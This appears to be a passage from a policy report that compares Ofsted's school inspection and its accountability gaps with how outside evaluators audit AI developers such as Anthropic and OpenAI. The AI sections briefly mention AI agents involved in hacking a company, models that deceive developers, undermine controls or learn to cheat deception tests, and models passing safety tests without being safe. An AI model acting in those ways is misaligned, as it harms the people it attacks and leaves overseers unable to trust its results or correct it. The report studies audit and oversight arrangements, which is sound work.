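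Ofsted had assessed the risk at these schools many times over those 13 years and had never seen enough in the data to justify a visit. If the new grades were right, about a fifth of the schools that had repeatedly passed the risk assessment were now below good, which is a problem for risk-based inspection.

### Had the schools got worse?

Amanda Spielman, then the chief inspector, thought the lack of inspection was at least partly to blame for outstanding schools losing their top grade. The results "show that removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better", she said, according to Schools Week's *Four in five outstanding schools lose top Ofsted grade*. The heads' association ASCL objected in Leader magazine (2023), pointing out that many of the schools had new leaders and had not been inspected under two previous versions of the inspection rules.

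Ofsted's education director was more cautious than Spielman. He told Schools Week that outstanding had become so demanding that a lower grade did not mean a school had declined in recent years. The 2019 rules put more weight on the curriculum, and the grades fit his explanation, with only 18% of the 371 schools outstanding for quality of education, compared with 34% for behaviour. But other schools show a similar gap, and a stricter standard for outstanding doesn't by itself explain why a fifth of the 371 fell two grades or more.

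According to Ofsted, only 16% of the outstanding primary and secondary schools that inspectors visited in 2018/19, under the old rules, kept the grade. Inspectors had visited most of those schools because of concerns. In 2021/22, under the new rules, they mainly visited the schools that had gone longest without an inspection, and almost the same share kept the grade. So either the risk assessments had been very poor at identifying schools in decline, or the new rules were tougher, or both.

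Some schools would have lost their outstanding grade under any inspection schedule. A school needs nearly everything to go right to earn that grade, and after 13 years the head and most of the staff may have left. This is regression to the mean again, over a much longer period. Covid-19 may also have made things worse for the schools that inspectors reached first.

FFT Education Datalab's *Previously outstanding secondary schools* (2022) found that the grades given to 104 secondary schools in the first year, including the downgrades, broadly matched the progress their pupils had made in the 2022 exams. Inspectors had no recent results to rely on when they gave these grades, because exams had been cancelled in 2020 and 2021. Of the 26 schools that stayed outstanding, 22 had a progress score of at least 0.5, meaning their pupils did at least about half a grade better per subject than similar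 pupils nationally. The progress scores of schools graded good and those graded requires improvement overlapped a lot, though.

FFT Education Datalab found that about 35% of the secondary schools that had gone 14 years or more between inspections kept the top grade, which implies that only about 15% of the rest did. If a lack of inspection had caused the decline, one would expect the schools with the longest gaps to have done worst. The comparison is imperfect, because inspectors may have visited some of the other schools sooner out of concern about them.

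The results then improved quickly. The figures for later years come from Ofsted's *Main findings* for the end of 2023:

| Previously exempt schools inspected in | Still outstanding | Below good |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 17% | 21% |
| 2022/23 | 20% | 13% |
| Autumn 2023 | 36% | 5% |

Schools can't have improved that much in a year. Whittaker reports in *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* that Ofsted said there was "no clear reason" for the rise, though it thought its summer 2023 events explaining the rules might have helped. Frank Norris, a former senior inspector, believed inspectors had become gentler after Ruth Perry's death in January 2023. The head of one school chain said schools always "learn to play the game" once new rules have been around for a while.

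John Jerrim, an education researcher at University College London, suggested that the order of the visits might explain the rise, because Ofsted had started with the schools that had gone longest without an inspection. This explanation is plausible for primary schools, which made up most of the group, but it fits badly with FFT Education Datalab's finding on secondary schools.

Perhaps the most useful comparison comes from lighter visits, in which inspectors give no grade but can flag that a school may have declined. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) reports that in 2023/24 inspectors raised such concerns at 38% of the outstanding schools that had been exempt and 26% of those that had not. Inspectors visited both groups in the same year under the same rules, so tougher standards can't explain the gap. But the schools that were never exempt were nursery schools, special schools and units for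 pupils outside mainstream education, which differ from ordinary schools in many other ways.

Ofsted could have settled much of this argument cheaply by inspecting 100 randomly chosen exempt schools a year. It would have known by about 2015 whether exempt schools were getting worse. Comparing results from before and after the 2019 rule change would also have shown how much of the later fall was due to the new rules.

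## Who holds school inspectorates to account?

Ofsted could have inspected a random sample of exempt schools every year, but nobody with power over it insisted. Ministers choose its head and set its budget, MPs question it, auditors examine its records, and schools complain about it and occasionally sue. These checks can make Ofsted explain itself and follow fair procedures, but they have hardly ever made it show that inspections improve pupils' learning.

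### Ministers, the board and MPs

The education secretary has the most power over Ofsted. Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, described the arrangements in *Ofsted's inspection of schools* (2018). The education secretary selects the chief inspector for a term of up to five years and appoints Ofsted's board members. The education department negotiates Ofsted's budget with the Treasury and can order inspections of particular schools, which it did 617 times in 2016/17.

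Freedman explains that ministers do not interfere with inspectors' judgements, but they do decide what Ofsted inspects, how much money it has and what happens to a school after a bad grade. Ofsted's spending fell by 40% after inflation between 2005–06 and 2015–16, even though it took on children's social care during that time. In 2022 ministers made schools liable to a forced change of management after two "requires improvement" grades in a row. Ofsted warned that schools might respond with short-term fixes. So the government is responsible for some of the pressure that heads blame on Ofsted.

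The board is closer to Ofsted's daily work, and by law it sets the chief inspector's priorities and targets. But its members depend on the minister for their posts. When Michael Gove was education secretary, the board's chair, Sally Morgan, was not reappointed, although the chief inspector wanted to keep her. The board doesn't seem to have been very demanding either. Ofsted's 2016 strategic plan listed nine measures of its quality, efficiency and effectiveness, and the National Audit Office (NAO) found that seven of them had no target.

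Parliament's Education Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, interviews the government's preferred candidate for chief inspector (Education Committee, *Ofsted's work with schools*, 2024). It can't veto the appointment. In 2016 it declined to endorse Amanda Spielman, and the education secretary appointed her anyway. The committee can also hold inquiries and question ministers in public, but governments don't have to accept its recommendations.

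### Missed visits and unknown effects

The NAO can examine Ofsted's records and report to Parliament, but it can't give Ofsted orders. In 2018 it found a mistake that Ofsted had overlooked. Ofsted's annual report had said it was meeting its legal duty to reinspect every non-exempt school within five years, but the NAO checked 17,503 schools and found 43 that inspectors had not reached in time. Ofsted had wrongly treated 32 of these as new schools after they expanded or merged. The chief inspector then wrote to the education secretary to correct the record.

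Those 43 schools were only 0.2% of the total. Ofsted did worse against the targets it had set for itself:

| Ofsted's target | What the NAO found |
|---|---|
| Complete all planned inspections | 65% completed in 2015–16, 84% in 2016–17 and 94% in 2017–18 |
| Return to inadequate schools within 18 or 24 months | Late for 78 schools (6%) between 2012/13 and 2016/17 |
| Return to good schools about every three years | Average gap in 2016/17 of 4.4 years for primary schools and 4.0 for secondary schools |
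| Inspect new schools in their second year | Late for 95 schools (9.6%) between 2012/13 and 2014/15 |
| Inspect new schools within three years (from 2015) | Late for 36 schools (7.8%) in 2015/16 and 2016/17 |

Ofsted came closer to some of its targets partly by relaxing them. It gave itself longer to reach new schools, and it let its regional directors postpone visits to "requires improvement" schools from 24 to 30 months in exceptional circumstances, such as the arrival of a new head. They did this for 692 schools in two years, more than a quarter of those due a visit.

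The main problem was a shortage of inspectors. In March 2018 Ofsted employed 15% fewer than it had budgeted for. When it stopped using private contractors in 2015, fewer than half of the contractors' inspectors who applied to stay on met its standards. So for years, contractors had been using inspectors Ofsted would not have hired itself.

All these figures count activity, which matters because schools can't learn from inspections that don't happen. But suppose that inspectorates in two countries each make 6,000 visits a year, publish their reports on time and receive few complaints, yet the visits improve teaching in only one of the countries. Both inspectorates would meet their targets. National exam results wouldn't show which one had improved teaching, because results can rise for other reasons. To measure the effect of inspection, somebody has to estimate what pupils would have learned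 without it, as researchers tried to do with the English test calendar and the Dutch lottery.

The NAO concluded that Ofsted did not know whether its inspections raised standards. The NAO had no estimate of its own, so it relied on surveys. In its survey of heads, 44% said their last inspection had led to improvements and 28% said it had not. In Ofsted's post-inspection survey, 91% of schools expected the findings to help them improve, but they were making a prediction, and they were giving it to the organisation that had just judged them.

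By then Ofsted had agreed new measures of its own performance, including the share of parents who find it a valuable source of information and the share of teachers who see it as a force for improvement. These are more informative than a count of visits, but they still measure opinion.

The NAO put the average cost of an inspection at about £7,200. The yearly total of £44 million comes to roughly £5.50 for each of England's eight million state pupils, so even a gain as small as the Dutch one might justify the cost.

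The government responded to the NAO's report with figures that can't show that Ofsted works. On the day the report came out, the Education Hub's *NAO report on Ofsted* (2018), a post on the education department's blog, pointed out that 1.9 million more pupils were in good or outstanding schools than in 2010. But Ofsted itself awards those grades, and some of them were more than ten years old. A minister who uses the grades as proof that government policy is succeeding also has little reason to question them.

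In the Tes article *'Ofsted's time is over. We need a new watchdog'* (2018), a union leader called the NAO's work the first independent evaluation of Ofsted since it was founded in 1992. Academics had studied Ofsted well before 2018, but it had operated for 26 years before an official audit of its value.

### Complaints that don't change the grade

A school that objects to its Ofsted inspection can raise the matter during the visit, then make a formal complaint, then ask for an internal review by a panel with one member from outside Ofsted. After that, it can go to an independent adjudicator appointed by the education department. The adjudicator examines how Ofsted handled the complaint and publishes an annual report.

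In 2017–18 Ofsted received formal complaints about 310 inspections, or 5% of the total. It upheld 105 of them fully or partly but changed no grades. It also changed none in the previous two years, and only three in each of the two years before that.

Ofsted took these figures as a good sign, and they may be. Its own quality checks had led it to change 17 overall grades in 2016/17, so it may have already caught the worst errors. But Freedman notes that appeals consider whether inspectors followed the proper process and don't involve reinspecting the school. Such appeals could easily miss a wrong grade. Ofsted could test for this with back-checks, in which a second team independently inspects a sample of the schools that complained.

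Complaints from schools also reveal only grades that are too harsh, because a school has no reason to object to a generous one. Of the 17 grades that changed after Ofsted's quality checks, nine went up and eight went down, so inspectors seem to err in both directions. Parents might complain about a generous grade, but they would first have to know that it was too high.

Many heads don't trust the process. In the NAO's survey, 115 heads thought their inspection result was unfair. Of these, 49 complained, and 41 of those were dissatisfied with the outcome. Among the 66 who did not complain, 30 said they didn't believe the process was fair or independent. These are small numbers, and people who lose a complaint are rarely satisfied, but the NAO still recommended a review.

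### The death of Ruth Perry

Ruth Perry was the head of Caversham Primary School in Reading, which Ofsted had rated outstanding and had not inspected for 13 years. The school was due an inspection because the exemption for outstanding schools had ended. Ofsted phoned at 1pm on 14 November 2022 to announce a visit the next day. The inspectors judged the school inadequate because of weaknesses in safeguarding, which covers how a school protects children from harm. Perry had no relevant history of mental illness, but her mental health deteriorated badly during and after the inspection, and she took her own life on 8 January 2023.

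At an inquest in December 2023, the senior coroner for Berkshire, Heidi Connor, concluded that the inspection had contributed to Perry's suicide. The legal test was whether it had contributed "more than minimally". In her *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths*, Connor (2023) said parts of the inspection had lacked fairness, respect and sensitivity, but stressed that the focus should be on the system, not individual inspectors.

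Connor used two imaginary schools to explain what was wrong with the overall grade. One is good in every respect except for safeguarding problems that it can quickly fix, and the other is dreadful at everything. Ofsted would grade both "inadequate", and both could face a change of management and job losses. At Caversham, the longest estimate of the time needed to fix the problems was 30 working days, so the school could have fixed them before Ofsted published its report.

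Ofsted also had almost no training or published policy on distressed school leaders. Its rules did not mention pausing an inspection because of a leader's distress, and a head who could not resolve a concern with the lead inspector had no clear way to take it further. Perry sought mental health support, but Ofsted's confidentiality rules left her feeling unable to discuss the likely result in any detail. Her employer, Reading Borough Council, thought the verdict was wrong and asked to comment on the draft report, but then did not.

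After Perry's death, Ofsted did not carry out a learning review, an internal study of what it should do differently, and no policy required it to. One would expect a board to demand such a review.

Coroners have little formal power over the organisations they criticise. Connor could only require Ofsted, the education secretary and the council to reply within 56 days, and they could have replied by explaining why they planned to do nothing. In Ofsted's reply, *Prevention of Future Deaths Report (Regulation 28)*, the new chief inspector, Martyn Oliver, apologised for the part the inspection had played in Perry's death.

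Ofsted then asked Christine Gilbert, a former chief inspector, to review how it had responded to Perry's death. A former head of Ofsted was not an obvious choice as an independent reviewer, but her review concluded that the response had been defensive and complacent. Ofsted published the review in September 2024, more than a year and a half after Perry died.

The Education Committee had opened its own inquiry in June 2023. Its *Ofsted and Government must rebuild trust and make major changes* (2024) reports wide agreement that schools need an independent inspectorate, and concern about the stress inspections cause. The committee asked Ofsted and the government to replace the single overall grade. According to the law firm Blake Morgan's *Ofsted's work with schools*, it also wanted a thorough review of the complaints process that would consider whether an independent body should handle complaints.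 Nearly six years earlier, the NAO had asked whether the process was fair and independent.

The government's first response was cautious. In April 2024 the Education Committee reported that ministers were listening to views on the single grade and would keep under review their policy of forcing some schools to become academies after two poor grades. Labour, which already planned to abolish the overall grade, won the general election that July and ended it for state schools in September. The coroner and the committee had made a strong case, but the change might not have come so soon without the election.

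### Report cards and the courts

Ofsted spent the next year designing a replacement. It had already held a public consultation, the Big Listen, which drew over 30,000 responses, and in February 2025 it consulted again on a specific plan. It introduced the replacement, a report card, on 10 November 2025. Inspectors now grade at least six areas of a school's work, including inclusion, achievement and leadership, on a five-point scale from "exceptional" to "urgent improvement". They judge safeguarding separately as met or not met, and explain each grade in a short text.

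The teaching unions objected that this was still a high-stakes system with even more grades. NAHT, the largest union for school leaders, wanted inspectors to write a description and give no grades, as they do in Wales and Northern Ireland. ASCL, another leaders' union, preferred a judgement of "met" or "not met". NAHT went to the High Court in May 2025 with the support of ASCL and the NEU, the largest teaching union. It argued that Ofsted had settled on the five-point scale before consulting anyone, and had not properly considered how the scale would affect teachers' mental health.

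In *NAHT v Ofsted* (2025), the judge, Saini, refused to let the case proceed, five days before the new inspections began. He accepted that the old system had harmed the mental health of school staff and that the new one might too, because any system of marking schools could have that effect. But he found no arguable flaw in Ofsted's procedure. Ofsted had described the five-point scale as a proposal, asked about workload and wellbeing, and commissioned an independent assessment of the likely effects on staff. It was not for the court to decide whether report cards were a good idea. NAHT then lost at the Court of Appeal (Whittaker, *NAHT loses appeal against Ofsted judicial review refusal*).

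Ofsted based its case largely on what parents wanted. In a YouGov poll it commissioned, 66% of parents wanted it to keep grading schools on a scale and 10% did not. In a separate poll for Schools Week, 65% preferred the new reports to the current ones. Ofsted argued that separate grades would be fairer than one overall label and that a short text beside each grade would make a borderline result less misleading. It also added an extra inspector to visits, trained inspectors in mental health and wrote a policy on pausing inspections.

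The polls are good evidence of what parents like, but they don't show that the grades are accurate or help pupils. Parents answering a poll also don't have to weigh clear information against a head teacher's health. Connor had complained that the old system failed to balance the two. Ofsted did at least consider both this time, though the alternative scales listed in its consultation didn't include having no grades at all, which NAHT wanted. Respondents could suggest that option, and Ofsted gave its reasons for rejecting it when it published its decision.

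Individual schools have fared no better in court. In *Governing Body of X v Ofsted* (2020), a school asked the courts to quash a report that graded it inadequate, and a High Court judge refused to block publication in the meantime. Ofsted inspected All Saints Academy in Dunstable a second time because of problems with the evidence from the first visit, and the two visits produced different conclusions. The school sued and lost. Cumiskey's *Ofsted wins High Court battle with school over 'inadequate' report* quotes the judge as saying that the court was "not a proper forum for policy disagreements". Courts can make Ofsted consult properly and act rationally, but a grade reached through a fair procedure can still be wrong.

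### A year of report cards

Report cards have not ended the dispute between Ofsted and schools. In June 2026, Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *Heads 'overwhelmingly negative' about new Ofsted inspections*, described an independent survey of 100 school leaders, some of whom vowed to leave the profession. The sample was small, but on 9 October the council of the school leaders' union ASCL went further and declared that it had no confidence in Ofsted's leadership, according to Whittaker (2026), in *ASCL council passes no confidence vote in Ofsted's leadership*.

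Within a week, the NEU had told Oliver to stand down (Chantler-Hicks, *Ofsted chief inspector 'must go', says NEU*, 2026). NAHT's executive also called for new leadership at Ofsted and authorised its officers to consider a strike ballot (Chantler-Hicks, *NAHT leaders' union joins calls for change of Ofsted leadership*, 2026).

By then the education secretary, Lucy Powell, had asked Ofsted to go "back to the drawing board", according to *Is Ofsted on the brink and is there a way back?* (Roberts, 2026). *Powell rejects claim that she 'undermined' Ofsted boss* (Tes, 2026) reports that she publicly stated her confidence in Oliver after Conservatives accused her of undermining him, and that she told MPs in November that the consequences of inspection need to change. In the latest article, *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026), published on 18 November,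 Oliver expects some changes soon and others next September.

One complaint is that the new grades are unfair to schools with many disadvantaged pupils. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?*, reports that in more than 3,000 inspections, such schools were more likely to get lower grades for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. This correlation can't show whether inspectors are marking schools down for the pupils those schools admit or whether the schools really are weaker. Freedman points out that allowing for pupils' backgrounds can entrench low expectations.

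The argument is almost entirely about stress, workload and fairness to schools. These are good reasons to change an inspection system, but hardly anyone in the dispute has evidence on whether a gentler system would be better or worse for pupils.

### Which warnings came in time?

In 2018, before anyone had connected long gaps between inspections with a death, the NAO warned that 1,620 schools had not been inspected for at least six years, and 296 of them for at least ten. Caversham Primary must have been among the 1,620, because it had last been inspected about eight years before the count. The NAO asked the education department to review how long schools should go uninspected, and the exemption ended in November 2020. An earlier inspection would not necessarily have gone better for Perry, since Ofsted would still have used the same system of overall grades and had no policy on distress.

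Freedman writes that critics in the 1990s already thought the grades too simple and the pressure on heads unfair, particularly in poorer areas. The unions kept repeating these criticisms, but nobody had a duty to investigate them. Inspectorates always face some resentment from the people they inspect, so the warnings were much easier to dismiss as special pleading than the coroner's findings were.

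Ofsted, through its internal checks, and the NAO, through its audit, found errors early because they looked for them before there was a crisis. The inquest and the Education Committee's inquiry began only after Perry had died. But the bodies that found problems early had little power to get them fixed, and ministers, who did have that power, kept the overall grade until 2024.

### Does anyone check whether pupils benefit?

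Other countries have the same difficulty. Sweden's inspectorate was instructed to evaluate itself, but Norgren writes that nobody had tested how its inspections affected pupils' results. His own study, which found a negligible overall effect, appeared in 2024, about two decades after Sweden brought inspection back. An inspectorate that chooses how to evaluate itself may well prefer to survey schools or count the faults they have corrected, because these figures are easier to collect and more likely to be favourable.

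The Dutch inspectorate did better, partly by accident. It picked some schools at random for its annual report, which let Luginbuhl, Webbink and de Wolf estimate its effect on test scores. De Wolf worked for the inspectorate, and the estimates were published even though they were small. A good measure of effect can embarrass an inspectorate, which may be one reason why inspectorates seldom ask for one. Reporting visits is safer, as it was for the officials in Madhya Pradesh who expanded a programme that had changed almost nothing in the classroom.

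Ofsted had a good opportunity to measure its effect when it introduced report cards. It began with volunteers, and 190 schools had volunteered for November 2025. But schools that volunteer for an inspection are probably more confident than the rest, so comparing them with other schools would be misleading. Ofsted could have run the old and new systems side by side for a year and assigned schools to them at random. This would have allowed a fairer comparison, though schools might have objected to being judged under different rules.

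A simpler method would give every school the same kind of inspection. Ofsted already has to decide which schools to inspect in the autumn and which in the summer, and it could do so by drawing lots among those due a visit that year. Researchers could then compare the two groups' results in the May tests. This would improve on Hussain's comparison of schools inspected in autumn and summer, because chance would decide the timing. It would not measure the deterrent effect, but it would cost almost nothing, and none of the bodies that oversee Ofsted seems to have asked for it.

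## Who audits AI developers now, and on what terms?

Ofsted can enter a school without the head teacher's consent. As of December 2026, the outsiders who look most closely at AI developers usually do so by invitation. The developer picks the assessor, and the two agree on what the assessor can see and publish.

The arrangements closest to periodic external audits are only months old. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents were involved in hacking a company that hosts AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. According to Apollo's *Principles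 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading developers committed in September 2026, after a run of such incidents, to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### METR's six desks at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it began giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools.

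Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may tell readers that Anthropic removed something and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

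Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both groups have desks at the company they examine and daily contact with its staff. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't make them leave.

METR has its own funding, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to a METR funding update. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work there this autumn, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

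Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the company admitted when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Schools, by contrast, don't choose and pay their own inspectors.

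Giving outsiders access also carries a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. METR is now a more attractive target because it has staff inside Anthropic.

### What METR has published so far

In May 2026, METR publicly criticised part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company makes its case about how dangerous its models are. METR (2026) reviewed the part on AI that automates AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small, used questions that were too coarse, and provided little information about the overall level of risk.

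The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was milder. It was published on 5 November and covers the August edition of the Risk Report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

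METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

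Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

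A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full version or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

This study does not quite test employee-like access, because it began two months before Anthropic announced the new terms. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from it, whereas the October announcement limits redaction to narrow categories. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The first assessment conducted entirely under the October terms should show whether they make more evidence available.

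### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined job, and none has unrestricted access to the company.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers). They can also read selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for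 further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that a released model passes OpenAI's deception tests honestly but an internal-only model has learned to cheat on them, the public would read only about the released model. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that Transluce can't settle with OpenAI's executives.

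Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The team will look at whether training rewards this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

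*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions on Apollo's reports, which include an unusual rule about conversations. For example, if an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

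The table compares the terms on which the three organisations publish.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can have removed | Narrow, agreed categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
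| What the assessor can say about removals | That they happened, and whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they had a meaningful effect on the conclusions |

METR's job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

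Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the details aren't settled.

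None of the four has published results from the programme yet. Transluce's six weeks run into January and Apollo's four months into the spring.

At both companies, the main consequence of a bad finding is bad publicity. No public body has to act on it, and no rule makes the developer delay a model. An assessor also needs the developer's consent to return, which gives it some reason to be tactful, although METR's May review shows that this doesn't always benefit the developer. Apollo warned in September that these assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

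### Google, Meta and the public testers

Other developers have given outsiders access under looser arrangements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote a single public report after the companies had approved which non-public details it could disclose.

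The review METR designed is the closest thing so far to a school inspection cycle. It examined companies instead of single models, and it was meant to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone was about to release a model. Because several companies took part at once, their results are easier to compare. But a company that dislikes its private report can stay out of the next round.

Outsiders have also investigated after something went wrong. METR studied how the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved, reasoned and worked together. School inspectors similarly make extra visits when they hear of a serious problem.

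Public AI safety bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, also test models, but they too depend on cooperation. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. White nevertheless wrote in the letter to the Commons committee that Anthropic greatly values its work with the institute. Both can be true, because a voluntary tester gets only the models a company chooses to share.

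### How researchers think audits should work

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, whose definition of an audit this report uses, have made the most detailed proposal for replacing one-off contracts. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from widespread use, such as addiction to AI. Auditors would judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, because a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks gives little protection if a thief can copy it and remove the refusals.

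An audit's conclusions also depend on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** matches the best practice of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. They recommend this as the minimum for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
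- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Suppose a developer says it never trains a model on transcripts of its own safety tests, since a model trained on them might learn to pass the tests without being safe. At a low level of assurance, the auditor might read the company's policy and ask the data team about it. At a higher level, the auditor would search the training data. At the top level, the auditor would also need to verify that the data on the company's servers was the data used in training, and nobody can yet do this reliably for a frontier model.

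METR's current access at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR can see much of the company from the inside, but six people can't check everything they are told.

Audit conclusions can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want event-triggered reviews and continuous monitoring as well as periodic assessments. Each finding would also come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically if those conditions changed. For example, if an auditor approved a safeguard on the condition that a particular filter stayed in place, the approval would end the day the company replaced the filter, so customers would not be relying on an outdated report.

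Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they had audited or auditing a company they had worked for. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. The public might see a redacted report, but the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. They also want a body to oversee the auditors. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the practical problems well but whose employers would get more work if the proposal were adopted.

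*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower proposal, that an outsider check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Many developers have published one, setting out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The paper discusses who could do the review, what reviewers could see, and how much they should publish and when, with a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage a company's reputation.

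A compliance review is easier to carry out than a full audit because the company has already written the standard. For the same reason, the review can't show whether the standard is too low. A developer that promised very little could pass every year, just as a Swedish school can pass an inspection of its legal compliance and still teach badly.

Developers have been more reserved. In August 2025 their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, published a report that treats third-party assessments as a complement to a company's internal testing. That leaves the company's own staff mainly responsible for judging its models.

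### What the law requires

Governments mostly require developers to document and publish how they manage risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies this as an emerging consensus across frontier AI rules. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all follow this approach, and none requires developers to hire an auditor to examine the whole company on a regular schedule.

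The EU comes closest to requiring outside checks. Its AI Act makes the developers of the most capable general-purpose models test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test each of these models. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for a suitable evaluator early enough and could not find one. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are so few qualified evaluators.

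The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, without an invitation from the developer. The Act sets no timetable for these evaluations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. A company that barely used any could apparently comply by saying so. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

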